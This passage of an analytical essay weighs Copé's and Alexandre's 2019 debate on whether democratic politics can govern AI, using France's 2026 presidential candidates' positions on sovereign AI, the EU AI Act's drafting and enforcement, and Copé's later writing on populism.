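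Copé belongs to the party Retailleau speaks for, but he does not necessarily share these views. Other parties were making similar arguments. A special issue on AI from Horizons (2025), former prime minister Édouard Philippe's party, described recovering Europe's economic and democratic sovereignty as existential. It attributed the lag to excessive regulation and Europe's lack of American-style venture capital and institutional investors. When the main parties discussed AI in Marseille in September 2026, they all wanted France to be competitive and sovereign, according to Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*. They disagreed on how, with the left wanting more regulation and the right wanting to leave entrepreneurs alone.

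On 4 December, five presidential candidates debated AI for almost two hours on the news channel BFMTV. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists them as Retailleau, Philippe, Marine Le Pen of the National Rally, the former prime minister Gabriel Attal, and Raphaël Glucksmann, the candidate of the Socialist Party and Place publique. All five called for "sovereign" AI (Loupia, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, 2026), but they disagreed about whose sovereignty they meant.

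Business AM reports that Le Pen and Retailleau put France first. Le Pen argued that the EU's slow search for consensus must not hold France back, and proposed a sovereign fund drawing on private savings. Attal and Glucksmann replied that without a single European market France could become a digital colony, the word the senators had used in 2019. Attal wanted €200 billion of public and private money over ten years, and Glucksmann wanted a European fund. Philippe preferred partnerships between certain European states.

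The Europeans have the stronger case in this dispute, at least for the most expensive systems, because France alone has less capital and a smaller market than the EU. Le Pen has a point about speed, especially if Retailleau is right that only two years remain. But he offers no evidence for that deadline, and his own data-centre targets run to 2035.

Le Pen and Retailleau also wanted exemptions from European data protection law and the AI Act to encourage innovation, while Philippe would simplify the rules but keep the essential protections. Exemptions might help French companies grow, but they would also reduce, at least for a time, the democratic control that technological sovereignty is supposed to protect.

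## What does Copé answer, and how have his views been received?

Copé's reply to Alexandre is about this kind of democratic control. He wants politics to matter more than ever because of our power over nature and ourselves, which the publisher's summary of his book with Alexandre calls "demiurgic", after the craftsman god who shapes the world in Plato's *Timaeus*. Politics would decide the future of humanity by regulating this power, hence the call to save politics in order to save humanity.

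The publisher presents the two texts as urgent warnings. Mamou-Mani had said that the digital apocalypse would not take place, but Copé seems to have thought that something like it might, unless elected governments stepped in.

### Four fields for regulation

Copé wants measures "at every level" on genetic manipulation, embryo selection, AI and the joining of neurons and transistors. The publisher's list ends in an ellipsis, so the book may cover other fields. There is no readily available excerpt or interview from 2019 that sets out the measures, but French law at the time gives some idea of what remained to be done.

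In November 2018, two months before the book came out, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. This would have been illegal in France, where the Civil Code has forbidden changing a person's genetic characteristics in order to alter their descendants since 1994. France also restricted the genetic testing of embryos, mainly to couples likely to pass on a serious disease, and parents could not use it to choose a more intelligent child. A new measure in either field would have needed another aim, such as persuading other countries to adopt similar bans.

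Fewer rules covered AI. European data protection law, which had applied since May 2018, restricted fully automated decisions about individuals, but France had no general law on AI. Brain implants came under medical device rules, which legislators had written mainly for patients rather than for healthy people who wanted to become more intelligent.

Parliament returned to several of these subjects in the bioethics law of August 2021. Doctors who use machine learning in a diagnosis or treatment must now make sure the patient knows. The law also lets the government ban techniques that alter brain activity if they seriously endanger health. Copé had left parliament by then, and there is no sign that his book influenced the law.

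French bioethics law partly supports both authors on whether legislators can keep pace with technology. The previous bioethics law, passed in 2011, required parliament to review the subject within seven years, and parliament took ten. But the 1994 ban covered CRISPR, the gene-editing tool He Jiankui used, which scientists developed only in 2012. Legislators had banned a purpose rather than a technique, so they did not need to foresee the invention. Banning a purpose is harder with AI, because the same chatbot can write a school exercise or propaganda, and its maker may not know which a user wants.

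### Do the two authors really disagree?

Alexandre and Copé disagree less than the publisher suggests. Alexandre could be right that politicians are guilty, and Copé that politics must become more important, since politicians may have failed at a job that nobody else can do.

Alexandre's accusation depends on part of Copé's reply being true. It makes sense to blame politicians only if they could have acted differently. If democratic politics were too slow to govern AI whoever was in charge, the fault would lie with the institutions or the pace of technology. Alexandre (2019) writes that technology and democracy become contradictory because the political class is not equal to the challenge, which implies that a better one could reconcile them.

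In *Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy*, the English version of the article, Alexandre calls for new people and also for a profound questioning of how democracy currently works. Copé emphasizes rescuing politics. He may have proposed reforms to parliament or the civil service in the book, but the publisher doesn't mention any or say whom Copé, a former minister, blames for the delay.

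Alexandre wants leaders who understand technology. Copé's position on elites has to be inferred mostly from his career, which he has spent in the kind of elite Alexandre finds inadequate: generalists who learn a subject when they become responsible for it. Such people can hire experts, and they may be better than engineers at winning a majority for a law. But they need to know enough to tell when an expert or a lobbyist is misleading them.

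The political class is also less uniform than Alexandre implies. Retailleau, the candidate of Copé's party, says he specialised in digital matters as a young senator in the 2000s. If so, at least one senior politician had the interest Alexandre was looking for, and France still fell behind. Politicians may need to understand the technology, but understanding it does not give them the money or the majority to act.

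The main weakness of Copé's reply is that it assumes politics has the capacity Alexandre says it lacks. Saying that politics must regulate AI does not show that it can, even if nothing else could do the job. Copé needs some reason to believe that institutions can learn quickly enough, attract competent staff and make powerful companies obey.

Copé's answer also depends on governments wanting to regulate. Stubbs (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, writes that leading figures in Silicon Valley have resigned out of fear of increasingly autonomous AI, yet regulation still doesn't seem to be on the agenda, because for the Americans slowing down would mean letting the Chinese take the lead. This problem is different from incompetence, since a government that fully understands the danger may still choose not to regulate if it expects its rival to carry on. A stronger French state would not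 solve it, but agreements between states might, and Copé may have had these in mind when he called for measures at every level.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Union's AI Act is the best available test of the reply, because elected governments and a parliament used it to try to do what Copé was asking for. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, a little over two years after the book. The draft regulated AI mainly according to its use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placing obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

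The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the member states had almost finished their common position and the European Parliament was still working on its own. Legislators then had to add rules for a kind of product the Commission had barely considered. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models and preferred codes of conduct. Mistral had also lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

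Negotiators nevertheless reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its obligations for general-purpose models in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those obligations by evaluating models, restricting their sale in the EU and fining providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

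Alexandre could point out that this took more than five years from the proposal, that the most important AI product of the period came out during that time, and that Europe had written rules for an industry based mostly elsewhere. He could also cite Cédric O's move as a small example of industry recruiting people who know how the state works, although Mistral is hardly one of the digital giants.

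The delay matters for elections in particular because the high-risk category includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, which would be after France's presidential election in the spring of 2027.

But Copé has a good answer. Legislators changed the bill while it was going through, and agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT came out, against the initial wishes of three of the largest member states. The Act also bans some of the practices Alexandre feared, including manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Its rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU.

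The history of the Act supports Alexandre's view that democratic procedures are slow but weakens his view that they cannot cope. The law came late, but it still matters because companies must follow its rules for each new model they release. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them well against companies with far more money and technical staff.

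The Act also shows why "politics" is an ambiguous answer. France was one of 27 governments with a say in the Act, and for a time it argued for weaker rules. Giving French politicians more power might therefore have led to less regulation of AI.

French and European politicians still disagree about whether the law was wise. In October 2026, *Ici l'Europe*, a programme shown on France 24 and the two parliamentary channels, asked whether Europe had been right before everyone else or too cautious. Poussart (2026), in *IA : « il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation »*, quotes the Green member of the European Parliament David Cormand, who sees an existential risk to civilisation and democracy. Loupia reports that in the presidential debate on 4 December, the candidates disagreed about European rules, taxing AI and public-sector jobs. This modestly supports Copé, because voters now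 have some choice about how the state should treat AI, even if many will choose a president for other reasons.

### How the 2019 book was received

There is little evidence of how the book was received. Substantial reviews, sales figures and records of joint appearances by its two authors are hard to find. The two may still have appeared together, since radio and television interviews often disappear from the internet, and a former party leader and a popular speaker on AI would normally have had little trouble getting invited.

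The remaining coverage is mostly about Alexandre. FEPS published an interview with him on 4 February 2019, five days after the book came out, in which he called managing intellectual inequalities the greatest challenge of the century. The author's note in The Progressive Post, FEPS's magazine, describes the book as "not translated" and does not mention Copé. The introduction to European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* does not mention him either, and presents the book as Alexandre's latest.

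An author's note is about its author, so the omission is not a judgement on Copé's half. But readers who discovered the book through the note would not have learned that it contained a reply by a former minister. Because nobody translated the book, few people outside the French-speaking world could find out. Alexandre was also better known on AI than Copé, so it is not surprising that his warning reached more people than Copé's reply.

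### Copé against the populists

Copé returned to the defence of politics in 2026 with *Quand les populistes trahissent le peuple* ("When populists betray the people"), which Plon published on 9 April. The day before, in an interview with RTL, a national radio station, he regretted that The Republicans were divided over the National Rally. He accused François-Xavier Bellamy, one of the party's members of the European Parliament, of being far too accommodating towards it. Copé wanted a right that was proud of its values and would not ally with the National Rally, and he warned that the Socialists had damaged themselves by working with the radical left. The published extracts of the interview are about alliances and do not discuss AI.

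By autumn he was also criticising the centre. On BFMTV on 1 November, he described the far right and far left as jaws closing on the country. According to AgoraVox, he said President Macron's government was in its death throes and that governing from the centre strengthened both extremes because it mixed right and left.

Copé's explanation of populism is therefore political, at least in these remarks, while Alexandre's is largely technological. Alexandre argues that AI creates losers who turn against elites, whereas Copé argues that voters who dislike the government go to the extremes when the moderate right and left no longer offer a clear alternative. Copé's explanation fits the years since 2017 fairly well. But neither centrist government nor AI can be the whole explanation, because Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the second round of the presidential election in 2002, after right and left had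 alternated in power for decades, and his daughter reached it in 2017, before Macron became president.

Copé and Alexandre have also associated with different political groups. The National Rally sits in the European Parliament with the Patriots for Europe. After the colloquium at which Alexandre spoke, the Patriots for Europe Foundation published his contribution, which praised ChatGPT as a tremendous intellectual revolution, and his debate with the philosopher Olivier Rey about what AI will do to civilisation. Giving a talk does not mean endorsing the host, but it is hard to imagine Copé speaking at the same event.

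Copé's own record on populism is open to criticism. While campaigning for the party presidency in 2012, he denounced "anti-white racism", a phrase associated with the far right, and told a story about thugs who snatched a child's *pain au chocolat* because it was Ramadan. Opponents accused him of copying the National Front (now the National Rally). He has consistently opposed an alliance with that party, but this does not rule out using its methods.

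### Does he fear AI more than Islamisation?

Four days after the book on populists came out, the right-wing magazine *Causeur* reported that Copé feared AI more than the Islamisation of France. The writer mocked the title of his book as unoriginal and presented him as an example of elites who had given up protecting the country. The writer also quoted his remark on RTL that it was "too late" to ban the Islamic veil in public spaces.

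*Causeur* is a hostile source, and Copé's own words about AI and Islamisation are not readily available, so readers cannot tell whether he volunteered the comparison or was answering a question, or what reasons he gave. The remark is consistent with his 2019 text, which treated technology as a power that could decide humanity's future. He may have had the same reasoning in mind, but this is a guess.

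*Causeur* criticizes Copé's views on Islam, but it overlooks part of his record on that subject. As leader of his party's deputies, he was one of the main promoters of the 2010 law that banned face coverings in public. Ranking one danger above another also doesn't mean dismissing the second. To show that he ranked them wrongly, a critic would need to compare how likely each danger is, how much harm it could do and what a government could still do about it.

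Copé's fear was not unusual by the end of the year. In October, six months after ridiculing him, *Causeur* published Stubbs's article on AI, which describes insiders who think it could kill humanity. Magazines can publish writers who disagree, but *Causeur*'s quarrel with Copé seems to be mainly about the National Rally. In November Copé called David Lisnard, the longtime mayor of Cannes, a populist because of his attitude towards that party and its ally Éric Ciotti. *Causeur* responded with another article against Copé, *Jean-François Copé qualifie David Lisnard de populiste* (Grimal, 2026).
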